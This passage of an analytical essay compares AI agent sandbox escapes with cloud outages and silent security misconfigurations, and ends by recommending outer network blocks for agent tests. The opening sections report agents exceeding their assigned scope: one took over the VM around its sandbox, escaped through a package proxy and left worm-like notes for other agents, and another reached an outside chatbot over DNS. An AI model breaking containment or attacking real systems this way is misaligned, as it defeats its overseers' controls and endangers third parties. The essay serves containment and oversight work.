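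The largest uncertainty is probably how the next model will behave. The rate at which past models left their assigned scope may be a poor guide to the rate for a new one. If the new model does so ten times as often, 5,000 runs carry the same risk that 50,000 did before. The harm from each incident can also change. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic separates the likelihood of a failure, which it says training and safeguards have steadily reduced, from the possible damage, which keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access.

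### Whether isolation is enough

The most obvious objection to the agent view comes from Anthropic, which believes that a properly sealed network would have prevented all its incidents. Even a reckless model could not have attacked real systems from a sealed sandbox, so on this argument the open network was the main fault and the model's character was secondary.

That is right about the incidents in Irregular's environments, but most of the harm also required a failure by the models. If they had stopped once they had good evidence that their targets were real, the open network would have done little harm. The network was much easier to fix, which is a good reason to fix it first, but not evidence that the agents behaved acceptably.

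The objection also assumes that testers can isolate an agent whenever they intend to. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, passes on a finding that a standard virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) can't contain an agent that is good at hacking, because the machine has too many features it could attack. One of OpenAI's agents took over the virtual machine around its sandbox and, when outbound controls blocked it, got out through the package proxy.

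In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, mostly assesses other people's arguments on this question. Green harshly criticises OpenAI's ordinary security and points out that it rebuilt the proxy without patching an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. This supports the practices view, but Green also notes that escapes continued after the summer's repairs. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot.

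Willison (2026) quotes a passage of Green's post that compares the notes OpenAI's agents left for each other on the package proxy to a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Green warns that email or shared documents could carry such instructions between people's personal agents. Checking each sandbox for a route to the internet would not reveal the proxy channel, because the notes never needed to leave OpenAI's network.

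Even if testers removed every shared service, they usually couldn't cut the sandbox off completely. Anthropic's guidance for outside testers bans internet access by default but permits one connection, because the agent's software has to reach the model that controls it.

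## Whether cloud outages repeat after their causes are known

If failures like those in the AI tests come mostly from skipped checks, an organisation that finds, publishes and repairs the cause of a failure should not have the same failure again. If system complexity is the main cause, the failure will probably recur in a slightly different form. Large cloud providers are a good test of these predictions because they have money, experienced engineers and strong reasons to stay online, and they have described several of their worst outages in detail.

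A fair test of whether outages repeat is whether a later outage involved a weakness that the provider had already identified in a postmortem and promised to fix. Under a looser definition, such as "a change broke something", almost any two outages would look alike. Requiring an identical fault would be too strict, because the same fault is unlikely to return once engineers have rewritten the code.

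Some apparent repeats fail that test. DynamoDB, a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), broke down in the eastern United States in 2015 and again in 2025. In both outages, the failure spread to other services that depended on the database, as AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes for 2015. But *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers* (Darrow, 2015) reports that a brief network disruption set off the first outage, whereas the second began with a flaw in AWS's own automation. Google also had an outage in July 2025, five weeks after a worldwide one with an unrelated cause. Google attributed the July outage to someone disconnecting the wrong network switch while replacing hardware (Pingoru, *Google Cloud incident*, 2025).

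### Changes that reach every machine at once

Cloudflare's servers, located in hundreds of cities, sit between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. In 2019, an engineer added a rule with a badly written search pattern to the company's web firewall (Graham-Cumming, 2019, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*). Matching the pattern used up the processing capacity of every machine that handled web traffic. Cloudflare lost about 80 percent of its traffic, and the outage lasted 27 minutes.

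The rule had passed human review and a large set of automated tests. The tests checked that the firewall blocked what it should and let everything else through, but they did not measure how much processor time it used. A few weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed a safeguard against runaway patterns while trying to reduce the firewall's use of processor time.

Cloudflare released ordinary software in stages, first to a site that only its employees used, then to some non-paying customers, then to three more sites and finally to the world. Firewall rules skipped these stages because new attacks require a fast response, so a new rule reached every machine within seconds. The rule that caused the outage was not urgent. Among other repairs, Cloudflare promised to release rules in stages like its other software, except during active attacks. Graham-Cumming thought the changes meant that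 "such an outage will never recur".

Google's worldwide outage in June 2025 spread in the same way. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's report. Google had added code to Service Control, the system that checks whether each request to its cloud is permitted and within quota. It released the code region by region from 29 May, but the faulty part ran only when the database contained a certain kind of policy, and there was none during the release. On 12 June a policy change introduced one, with some fields accidentally blank. The database copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

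Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had turned the new code off everywhere within 40. The largest regions took up to about two hours and 40 minutes to recover, because so many programs were restarting that they overloaded the database they all needed. Google promised to spread such data gradually in future, even when the business needs it to spread quickly. Cloudflare had explained the danger of instant worldwide changes six years before, but Google was not repeating a mistake of its own, so the case shows that the weakness is common without showing that anyone failed to learn from it.

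### Two Cloudflare outages in 17 days

Cloudflare repeated its own mistake. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), a post by the company's chief executive, traces what he calls its worst outage since 2019 to a security improvement. Engineers were changing the permissions on a database so that each query would run under the account of the person or program that made it, which would stop one bad query from affecting other users. The change also let accounts see a second, internal set of tables. Every five minutes, a program queried the database for the columns of a particular table without specifying which set to use. The query had previously returned each column once, but now it returned duplicates.

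The program used the answer to build a file for Cloudflare's bot detection, which estimates how likely each visitor is to be automated. The file lists the traits the detection model uses. The model used about 60, and the software on each server had set aside memory for 200. The new file listed more than 200. The software detected this, but nobody had written code to handle the error, so the program that carried customers' traffic crashed.

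The database change was going out gradually, which mainly made the outage harder to diagnose rather than limiting the damage as it should have. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had handled the query, and every new file went quickly to the whole network, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, and by coincidence Cloudflare's status page, which runs on unrelated systems, went down at the same time. They took about two hours to become confident that the file was the cause. They had a good version in place worldwide at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, and restored the last services at 17:06.

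Prince listed four repairs. Cloudflare would treat configuration files it generated as cautiously as files from users, add more global "kill switches" to turn features off, stop error reports from overloading its systems, and review how every part of its traffic software behaves when errors occur. The list did not include releasing configuration in stages, although Cloudflare told hundreds of customers directly about plans to stop single updates from causing widespread harm.

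On 5 December, Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Its firewall had to inspect larger requests than before, and engineers released that change in stages (Cloudflare, 2025). The staged release worked as intended, revealing that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers turned it off. But they used a different system to do this, one that sends settings to every server within seconds and that the company had placed under review after the November outage.

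To turn the tool off, engineers used a kill switch on a set of test rules. They followed the written procedure and had used kill switches many times, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then failed when it tried to read the results that the rule would have produced. The bug had been in the code for many years. For 25 minutes, customers who accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic got errors.

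The faulty code was different in each outage. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one. In November the new version returned errors while the old one only miscalculated bot scores, and in December only the old version failed. Moving customers faster would have prevented the December outage but made the November one worse.

Both outages began with a configuration change that reached the whole network at once, and both involved code that relied on its input being valid. Cloudflare believes the repairs it was planning would have helped to prevent the impact in December, but it had not finished them in the seventeen days between the outages, which is very little time to rebuild how a global network receives its settings. The December outage therefore gives little reason to think such repairs fail, but it is good evidence that the period before they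 are ready is dangerous.

The gap of more than six years since 2019 is harder to explain away. In a plan published on 19 December, Cloudflare acknowledged that it had never used its software release method for configuration changes in general. It may have kept its 2019 promise for firewall rules without extending the practice to other changes, or the practice may have lapsed. The plan doesn't mention the earlier promise.

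### An outage caused by the repairs

Cloudflare called the plan "Code Orange: Fail Small" and gave it priority over all other work. The company planned to release every configuration change in stages, review how its systems behave when something fails, and make sure staff could reach their tools in an emergency.

On 20 February 2026, one of these improvements caused an outage. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff had to remove them by hand when a customer wanted them removed. Engineers considered this risky, so they wrote a program to do it. Tuber and Trumic (2026) show the faulty line in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*. The program was supposed to request only the addresses waiting for deletion, but it sent that condition without a value. The server treated the empty value as no condition and returned every customer's addresses, which the program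 began deleting.

An engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of the total. Customers using those addresses became unreachable over the internet. In a much older accident with almost the same logic, Google's software read an empty list as "no filter" and erased disks around the world.

Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, points out that Cloudflare was automating a dangerous manual task to make it safer when it hit a new bug in the automation. Cook's warning that repairs create places for new faults seems right in this case. Recovery was also slow because the system for quickly returning to a known good state was another unfinished repair. Hochstein thinks this is unavoidable, since repairs take time and the risk remains until they are ready.

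A company can sometimes reduce the risk of another outage before it finishes the repair. Before its December outage, Cloudflare could have limited its instant configuration system to urgent changes, and turning off an internal testing tool probably wasn't urgent. It announced a freeze on network changes only after that outage.

Cloudflare declared its *Code Orange* programme complete in a report of 1 May 2026, apparently a few weeks after the end-of-March deadline. It now releases most internal configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if something breaks. Engineers can add any kind of setting to this system, not only the bot-detection file and the kill switch. The company also used its lessons to write coding rules that AI reviewers apply to every change, and it believes these rules would have caught the bugs behind both 2025 outages before release. That may well be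 right, but the company wrote the rules after finding those bugs, so this doesn't show that the rules would catch new ones.

Smaller configuration errors continued during this work. Cloudflare reported that in January 2026 an error in an automated routing policy caused a router in Miami to announce routes that it should not have. The error involved one data centre, which is at least consistent with the programme's aim of making failures smaller.

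### Why the existing checks passed

Nearly all these outages happened despite a check designed to prevent roughly that kind of failure. Google's staged release in 2025 could not test code that did not run during the release, and Cloudflare's kill switch had worked well on other kinds of rules. Before Cloudflare's February 2026 outage, its engineers had tested the steps a customer would take to remove addresses, but not what would happen if a program made the changes on its own. The data in their test environment was also not realistic enough to reveal the problem.

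AWS's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 shows how the result of a correct check can become outdated while a program is running. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes automation that updates the address records other systems use to find the DynamoDB database. One component writes plans for these records, and three independent copies of a second component apply them. Before a copy starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in place.

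1. One copy passed this check, then ran into unusual delays and worked very slowly.
2. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy reached the main record and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age, although it was now the one in use. The main record was left empty, and none of the copies could repair it.

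AISI's judgement that open internet access was an acceptable risk went out of date in a similar way, though over months instead of minutes.

Timing faults like this are fairly common. In a blog post on cloud outages, Mytton quotes a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud that attributes 13 percent of the bugs behind its incidents to timing, often because two processes tried to use the same data. Incorrect constant values accounted for another 7 percent. Mytton assumes that other large providers would have similar figures, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

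A check can also measure the wrong thing. On 20 October 2026, part of Google's London region lost power. According to Google Cloud, the building had two grid supplies, and staff had disconnected one for repairs. When an underground cable fault cut off the other, backup generators should have started. But their controller measured voltage on the outer side of the disconnected supply's open switch, where the line was still live, so it detected normal power and didn't signal the generators to start. The backup controller ran identical logic and had the same fault. The batteries ran out within minutes, and the disruption lasted about six hours.

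Google also had a configuration failure in February 2026, in the service that filters unsafe content for its Gemini models. A settings change made some requests run code that broke the service, and customers got errors for almost two hours. The failure resembled the June 2025 outage, when a new setting activated code that had never run. Google does not report how quickly the February change spread, so it's hard to tell whether Google didn't use the gradual release it had promised or used it and it didn't help.

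### Automation that removes too much

An AWS engineer caused the best-known outage of this kind in February 2017 while investigating slow billing software for S3, the company's file storage service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) says that the engineer meant to take a few servers out of use but entered one value incorrectly and removed far more. AWS then had to restart two essential parts of S3 completely. It had not done this in its larger regions for many years, during which the service had grown enormously. S3 took more than four hours to return to normal.

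AWS changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and never leaves a system with fewer than it needs. AWS also began checking whether its other operational tools had similar safeguards.

In June 2019, much of Google's network in the eastern United States was congested for about four hours after maintenance software stopped the programs that control the network. Google Cloud (2019) attributes the outage to two normally harmless settings and a software bug. The settings allowed a rare type of maintenance to stop these programs, and the bug let the software stop them in several locations at once. Google wrote that its review aimed to eliminate "the entire class of similar problems".

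Whether Google eliminated that class of failure depends on how broadly the class is defined. In October 2019 a network control system failed again, but only in one zone, where Google Cloud (2019) reports that about a fifth of the virtual machines lost all their traffic for two and a half hours. In May 2024 new machines in many regions started up without a network, according to IsDown's *Outage in Google Cloud* (2024). Google clearly did not eliminate failures of network control in general, but these later cases are not evidence against the narrower claim that it eliminated failures in which maintenance software stops network control in several places at once.

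AWS's 2025 outage also involved removing too much equipment from service, although that did not start the outage. The database was working again in less than three hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had too large a backlog to make progress, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. New machines later came into service before their network connections were ready. This caused automatic health checks to fail, and the automation took equipment out of use even when it was working. Engineers eventually turned off part of this automation. The disruption lasted more than 14 hours.

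Afterwards AWS promised to limit how much capacity these health checks can remove, a safeguard much like the one it had added to its S3 tool eight years earlier. The 2017 review covered operational tools, and a health check may not have seemed like one. In 2026 Cloudflare promised a similar limit that would automatically stop deletions that are too fast or too broad.

### Recovery tools that fail with the service

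The clearest repeats involve the tools engineers use to fix an outage. Cloudflare's staff log in to their internal systems through Cloudflare's own products, so the July 2019 outage locked them out of the controls they needed. Few people had practised the workaround, and some staff had also lost their access because they rarely used the control panel. Graham-Cumming listed these problems among the causes and suggested practising the workaround.

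In December 2025 Cloudflare reported that security systems had again kept staff from their tools in both of that year's outages. The company had publicly identified this weakness six years earlier and knew how to address it, but it built backup routes into 18 key services only after the December report. In April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 people.

Google's outages in 2019 and 2025 are almost as clear an example of a repeated failure. In 2019, network congestion slowed down the tools for diagnosing it. Google promised to make its emergency tools, including those for informing customers, robust to "network failures of this kind". In 2025, a fault outside the network took down the service that reports outages to customers along with everything else, and Google took about an hour to post its first report.

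AWS did better, though not perfectly. For the first two hours of the 2017 outage, it could not update its public status page because the software for editing the page depended on S3. AWS then spread that software across several regions, and the repair seems to have worked. In 2025 its customer support site failed for a different reason. The site moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account information returned invalid answers, which locked out legitimate customers.

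### Whether providers finish their repairs

Few providers publish enough to show whether they finish the repairs they promise. Cloudflare's 2019 post listed seven repairs, of which two were done, two had due dates, and three had no date. Those three included the staged release of firewall rules, which later turned out to matter most.

Google's report on the London power failure is much better because it lists 13 actions for the data centre, each with a date. By early November 2026, Google had completed six of them, including correcting the controller and fully testing the generators, and it expected to finish the others between 6 November and 18 December. One of the unfinished actions was to check the same kind of controller at similar sites around the world. The two actions for Google's cloud services had no dates.

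Cloudflare's 2026 programme is unusual because the company published both a plan with a deadline and a report on its completion. The report also mentions work to make the company's backlog of preventive repairs more visible internally, so presumably not everyone there could see it before. Still, outsiders can't tell what share of promised repairs the large providers finish, or how long those repairs usually take.

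Providers often switch off the system that caused an outage before they repair it. AWS disabled its address automation worldwide in October 2025 and promised to fix the timing fault before turning it back on. Google did much the same with its maintenance software in 2019, and in 2025 it froze changes to Service Control. OpenAI, by contrast, restarted its hacking tests two days after shutting down its package proxy. Keeping a system off until the repair is ready causes some inconvenience, but the provider doesn't have to rely on having found every fault.

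### What the public record leaves out

The outages above are a small and unrepresentative sample. AWS commits to publishing a summary only for problems with broad and significant effects, such as the failure of a large share of a service or a total loss of power. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019) found that providers are sometimes very open about their failures but more often offer little or no comment, and sometimes don't admit to an outage at all. Uptime, which advises data centres, thought mandatory reporting unlikely. Public bodies evaluate the safety of cars, but *Cloud Uptime Archive* points out that cloud services have no standard evaluation of reliability.

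This selection can mislead in both directions. If a repair turns a worldwide outage into a problem in one city, the provider will probably never write about it. Readers then see the repairs that failed and miss many that worked. But providers also rarely connect an outage with an earlier one, so they may hide repeats too. (Cloudflare's December post, which discusses the November outage at length, is an exception.)

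The record also lacks a count of the changes that went well. In the 60 days up to its 2019 outage, Cloudflare handled 476 requests to change firewall rules. One outage per 476 requests would overstate the failure rate, because the count ends at the outage. By Prince's account, more than six years passed before another outage stopped most of the company's traffic. At the same pace, engineers would have changed the rules more than 18,000 times in that period. That is a good record, though it may be due partly to luck rather than to the repairs.

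Even simple figures in these posts need checking. Cloudflare's December plan says the November outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, while Prince's timeline shows about three hours. Prince writes that the faulty file doubled in size, but doubling 60 traits gives only 120, well below the limit of 200 that the file exceeded. The February post gives a total of six hours and seven minutes, but the total from its timeline is an hour shorter. These errors don't change the explanation of what went wrong, but they suggest that companies write these posts quickly and that outsiders seldom check them.

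*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016), the largest study of public reports, used 1,247 news stories and postmortems to examine 597 unplanned outages at 32 popular internet services between 2009 and 2015. The services averaged between two and three publicised outages each per year, so one that avoided outages after its first few postmortems would have been exceptional. But the study doesn't settle how often failures repeat, because an average can't show how many outages had a cause that the provider already knew.

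muratbuffalo (2016), reviewing the study in *Paper Review*, presents its main question as why outages continue when services keep spare copies of nearly everything. The later postmortems give a partial answer. Spare copies protect against a broken machine, but much less against a mistake that all the copies share. Google's two controllers in London ran the same faulty logic, and Cloudflare's servers all received the same file.

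### The exact fault and the wider class

The table pairs each main promise with a later failure at the same provider. The last column gives a judgement on whether the provider had promised to fix the weakness behind the later failure.

| Company | Promise | Later failure | Did the promise cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2019 | Release firewall rules in stages, except during attacks | A bot-detection file and a kill switch reached the whole network at once (2025) | Not the file; arguably the kill switch, which disabled firewall test rules |
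| Cloudflare, 2019 | Create an emergency way to run the customer dashboard off its own network | The dashboard mostly worked, but most customers could not log in because the login page used another product that had failed (November 2025) | Partly |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Review how all its traffic software behaves when something fails | An old bug in that software stopped traffic (December 2025) | Yes, but the work was unfinished |
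| AWS, 2017 | Limit how much capacity a tool can remove, and check other tools | Automatic health checks removed working equipment (2025) | Unclear |
| Google, 2019 | Make emergency tools robust to similar network failures | The service for informing customers failed in an outage of another kind (2025) | No |
| Google, 2025 | Spread global data gradually and keep new features off by default | A configuration change broke the filter for Gemini models (February 2026) | Unclear |

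None of the later failures had exactly the same fault as the earlier one. The providers seem to be good at preventing a particular pattern, command or line of code from causing a second failure. But the new fault was usually similar to the old one, and often just outside the wording of the provider's promise. Cloudflare, for example, promised to be careful with firewall rules and then had a failure caused by a different kind of setting.

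This qualifies the practices view but does not refute it. The weaknesses were easy to name, and the providers often knew the remedy and already used it elsewhere. But an organisation can carry out a promised repair properly and still leave the same weakness in a neighbouring system. Only some of these cases resemble the accidents Perrow described, in which faults combine in ways nobody could have understood beforehand. AWS's timing fault comes close, but releasing an untested setting to every machine at once does not fit that description.

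The wider repair takes far more work. Within two weeks of the 2019 outage, Cloudflare had inspected all 3,868 of its firewall rules for similar patterns. Changing how every kind of setting reaches its network took several months and involved nearly every engineering team. After an outage, teams are under strong pressure to do the quicker repair first, and the urgency may fade before anyone starts the longer one. Cloudflare seems to have begun the wider repair only after the November 2025 outage, more than six years after the 2019 one.

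Cloudflare's new system is probably the best current test of whether a provider can eliminate a whole class of error. If another ordinary configuration change takes down most of the company's network in the next few years, the complexity view will look much stronger. A failure confined to one small group of customers would support the practices view, but it might be too small for outsiders to hear about.

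## How silent security misconfigurations differ from outages

Providers and their customers noticed most of those cloud outages within minutes because something people were using had stopped. An open path out of a sandbox doesn't stop anything from working, and the agent performs as well as before or slightly better. Cloud providers have a mixed record of learning even from obvious failures, so that record is probably too optimistic a guide to failures that nobody notices.

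Hidden faults cause outages too. The bug behind Cloudflare's December 2025 outage had been in its code for years, but customers got errors as soon as a kill switch triggered it. An intruder can exploit a security misconfiguration without the owner noticing, so the harm can stay hidden as well as the fault. An outsider took customer data from the US bank Capital One on 22 and 23 March 2019. Capital One says it discovered the breach on 19 July, two days after an outside researcher reported a configuration fault. Among the AI incidents, the longest delay before discovery was about seven months, for the January 2026 break-in that Anthropic missed in its first search.

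### Remedies that need a visible failure

Staged release, the main remedy in the outage postmortems, works because engineers watch the first few machines and stop if something breaks. If a change opens a network path, nothing breaks, so the change reaches every machine and engineers believe it is safe. Automatic reversal has the same weakness. Both could still help if engineers added an artificial signal, such as an alarm that goes off when a machine in the first group can reach a public website.

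Operators also hear about only one kind of firewall error. A firewall that is too strict stops some program from working, and somebody complains, but everything works when it is too loose. Each complaint is a reason to open something, so settings tend to get looser over the years, even if nobody decides to accept more risk.

Machines rented from AWS can get their access credentials through an old interface or a newer, safer one. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), which uses data from thousands of the monitoring company's customers, found that 70 percent of the machines had used only the newer interface over two weeks, but owners had switched off the old one on just 32 percent. So on nearly two machines in five, owners had left open a route that nothing seemed to need. Some may have feared that closing it would break a program that runs only once a month.

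Reversing a bad change usually restores a service, but it doesn't retrieve anything that has already leaked. El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich searched publicly accessible cloud storage for passwords and access keys and found 215 that still worked (*The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, 2025). After the researchers notified them, some owners closed the storage but left the key valid, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it. Removing the malicious package from Anthropic's tests likewise didn't help the systems that had already run it.

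Someone who closes an open path therefore also has to work out what went through it, which requires logs. Among Datadog's customers, more than a quarter of AWS-managed container clusters kept no audit logs. AWS leaves these logs off by default.

### Storage that anyone can open

A misconfigured test environment resembles exposed cloud storage much more than it resembles an outage. Cloud providers keep customers' files in containers called *buckets*, and each owner decides who may list, read or change the files. If an owner makes a bucket public by mistake, the owner's programs keep working, but anyone who finds or guesses the bucket's name can access it.

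Public accounts of silent misconfigurations are also less detailed than outage postmortems, which often give the time of each step to the minute. Companies have attributed several well-known breaches to open buckets, but according to *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), none of the public accounts documented how the attackers found the buckets.

Researchers have filled part of this gap with decoys. In *Stratosphere*, Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) set up 35 vulnerable buckets on AWS and got their first unsolicited visitors within 24 hours. AWS took four months to warn them. Over those months, their decoys on AWS and two other clouds received 563 requests. Nobody tried to write to the buckets, although anyone could have, and only two visitors seem to have looked through the open files by hand. Strangers evidently find open buckets quickly, but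 most of these visitors did no damage.

Cable and colleagues also searched real buckets for files that strangers had left in bulk, many of them notes warning the owner that anyone could write there. They counted 7,475 such messages in 4,769 buckets. In 46 percent of cases, the owner kept uploading files afterwards, sometimes for up to eight years. The researchers conclude that these owners never noticed, which is the most likely explanation, though some may have read the note and ignored it. This method can't detect intruders who steal data by reading files, because they leave nothing behind.

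Telling owners directly works better, but it doesn't always work. El Yadmani and colleagues reported 160 of the leaked keys in their study to the owners, who fixed 95. Most of the other 65 presumably stayed unfixed even though the owners had been told, which would be unlikely with an outage.

### Permissions that are too broad

Capital One's breach involved a misconfigured firewall that an outsider could trick into making requests on the outsider's behalf, according to Infosec Institute's *Lessons learned*. The bank had also given this firewall permission to read every stored file. A firewall has to inspect traffic, but it is hard to see why it would need to read credit card applications. The breach is often grouped with cases of exposed storage, although the files were not simply open to the public. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that the breach affected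 more than 106 million customers.

Either fault would have done much less harm alone. With narrower permissions, the outsider would have got control of a firewall's requests and little else. OpenAI's package proxy had a similar combination of faults, because agents could exploit a service that they were allowed to use and that had more access than its job required. A rule that keeps buckets private would not have helped Capital One, since the firewall was an authorised reader. (The bank also had compliance requirements to meet, and Neto, Madnick and colleagues, in *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, ask why these did not prevent the breach.)

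Excess permission, like an open path, is silent because the program still works, whereas a program with too little access fails and its owner finds out. Five years after the Capital One breach, Datadog found that 17.6 percent of its customers' AWS machines had excessive access to data, such as permission to read every bucket in the account. Datadog reports some improvement over the previous year.

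NSA and CISA (2023), the US signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, listed the ten misconfigurations their teams saw most often in large organisations. These include software left on its default settings, poor separation of ordinary and administrator privileges, too little monitoring inside the network, networks without internal barriers, and careless handling of credentials. The faults in OpenAI's case would fit several of these categories.

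The agencies found these faults mainly by looking for them. CISA's assessors alone had examined more than 1,000 networks, sometimes by imitating attackers. The agencies also found faults while responding to real intrusions. When a fault produces no complaints, deliberate searching is often the only way to find it before an attacker does.

The NSA and CISA list of ten misconfigurations partly supports both the practices view and the complexity view. The agencies write that properly trained, staffed and funded teams can apply the known remedies, but they also call the weaknesses systemic and found them in organisations with mature security. They ask software makers to ship safer defaults so that less depends on each customer. The list is unranked and gives no frequencies, so it can't show whether any of the ten is becoming rarer.

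### Whether a safer default reduced exposure

In April 2023, AWS changed a default setting for storage buckets, which should be the best natural test of whether a provider can end a recurring silent error. Buckets had already been private by default before the change. AWS says in its *Heads-Up* that this had always been the case, and Continella, Polino and colleagues describe the same default in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (2018). Owners, or the programs they used, had been making the buckets public.

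Since the 2023 change, one mistaken permission is no longer enough to make a new bucket public. In 2018, AWS introduced a setting called Block Public Access, which overrides any permission that would make a bucket public. Every new bucket since April 2023 has started with it on. To make one public, the owner must first turn the setting off, which requires a particular permission, and then grant access.

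The change affected only new buckets created through programs and scripts. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) states that existing buckets would stay as they were. The block had already been on since 2018 for buckets created by hand in AWS's web console.

There is little sign that the 2018 step solved the problem. Cable and colleagues measured the share of AWS's public buckets that let strangers write files, delete files or change permissions. The share fell in 2017 and 2018, around the time of a new AWS scanning service and a series of security articles, then rose again within a year and was higher in 2020. Buckets last updated in the final year of their data were about four times as likely to be vulnerable as those last updated ten years before. Part of that gap may exist because owners of the older buckets had a decade to fix or delete the vulnerable ones.

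Nobody seems to have published a good before-and-after comparison of the change for the years around 2023. The table lists the closest comparisons.

| Comparison | Earlier figure | Later figure | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AWS buckets open to the public (Continella and colleagues, then Datadog) | 14.2% could be listed (2018) | 1.5% (2023) | Entirely different samples |
| Open AWS buckets in a public index (El Yadmani and colleagues) | 375,451 (July 2023) | 316,180 (January 2024) | Starts after the change |
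| Share of AWS buckets effectively public (Datadog) | 1.5% (2023) | 1.48% (2024) | Both figures come after the change |
| Share of Microsoft Azure storage containers effectively public (Datadog) | 5% (2023) | 2.6% (2024) | Other causes probably contributed |

The apparent fall from 14.2 to 1.5 percent is the least reliable comparison. Continella and colleagues found their 240,461 buckets by guessing names and searching internet records, so they mostly saw buckets that had simple names or visitors. Datadog sees all its customers' buckets, including ones that outsiders would never find, and these customers already pay for monitoring.

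The public index is no better as a measure of the trend. Its operators remove buckets on request and have improved their searching over the years, and El Yadmani and colleagues see no pattern in its totals. Between July and September 2023, the count of open Azure containers halved and the count for Google's cloud fell by nearly three quarters, but Microsoft did not change its default until November. Since counts can fall that far without a new default, the 16 percent fall for AWS is very weak evidence of a trend.

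Datadog's two figures for the share of AWS buckets that are public come from consistent data, and they barely differ. Over the same year, the share of buckets with the block on rose from 73 to 79 percent. If that rise had come entirely from new buckets with the block on, the total number of buckets would have grown by nearly 30 percent and the public share would have fallen to about 1.2 percent. The public share didn't fall that far, so owners had probably turned the block on for many older buckets that were already private, or had kept creating public ones. Some of the new public buckets would be deliberate, since a public bucket is a reasonable place for a website's images, and Datadog's figure doesn't separate those from mistakes.

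Microsoft's change has the most encouraging numbers. Since November 2023, Azure has blocked public access by default on new storage accounts, and the public share of containers fell from 5 to 2.6 percent in about a year. Datadog considers secure defaults extremely powerful, partly on this evidence, but the default alone could explain the drop only if storage grew remarkably fast. It applied only to new accounts, so if every old public container had stayed public, the total number of containers would have had to almost double for the share to fall that far. Otherwise, owners must have made many old containers private or deleted them, which the new default did not require.

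Tafani-Dereeper reports in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that public buckets were still leaking medical records and database backups in 2025, and that adoption of blocks on public access was levelling off. Scans by the security company Tenable from October 2024 to March 2025 found sensitive data in nearly one in ten public buckets, according to CIO Dive. Cable and colleagues had found 10.6 percent in 2021, though they judged sensitivity by file names, and the similarity may be a coincidence.

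The evidence isn't good enough to say whether AWS's 2023 default reduced accidental exposure. AWS could probably settle the question by using its own records to compare buckets created shortly before and shortly after April 2023. Buckets created in the web console could serve as a control group, because their default did not change. AWS would also have to separate buckets made public deliberately from those exposed by mistake, perhaps by checking which owners made their buckets private after a warning.

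### Why defaults still matter

Evidence suggests that people keep default settings. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that Azure creates long-lived access keys by default for its AI services, and that 97 percent of organisations using those services leave this setting unchanged. The 2024 edition reports that a third of the virtual machines on Google's cloud had sensitive permissions because they ran under a default account with broad access.

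New defaults also reach new systems much faster than they reach old ones. In the 2024 data, the old credential interface was off on 42 percent of AWS machines launched in the previous two weeks, but on only 10 percent of those more than a year old. AWS had begun making the safer setting the default in some products, but awareness had also grown, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the defaults.

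Simpler settings may help less than one would expect. Cable and colleagues blame AWS's poor results on its complexity, with more than 100 separate permissions compared with 14 at Google. Among public buckets whose permissions they could read, strangers could write or delete files in 13 percent at AWS and 6 percent at Google. But the figure was 57 percent at the Chinese provider Alibaba, which offers only three settings. One of those three lets anyone both read and write, so an owner who picks the wrong option gives away a lot at once. (They could read the permissions of only 123 public Alibaba buckets, so the exact figure is shaky.)

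### What carries over to agent tests

An unintended route to the internet from an agent's sandbox is even harder to notice than a publicly accessible storage bucket. Strangers can find an open bucket, and a few of them leave a warning, but nobody outside can see that a test machine has such a route. The agent in the sandbox will often be the first to discover it, so testers can't count on a researcher to warn them, as one warned Capital One.

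The pressure to loosen settings is similar. When a blocked network connection stops an agent from installing a package, the task fails and an engineer has to investigate. Allowing the connection prevents that failure and may raise the agent's score. Testers could make a sensible fix for each failed task and still end up with a network that none of them would have approved as a whole.

AWS's second lock would also work well for agent sandboxes. Testers could put a separate control around the sandbox that blocks all outgoing traffic, whatever the sandbox's own firewall allows. Traffic would then stay blocked even if a rule that allowed everything during setup was left in place by mistake. The people who write test scenarios should not be able to remove this outer block, because they suffer when a task fails and so have a reason to turn it off.

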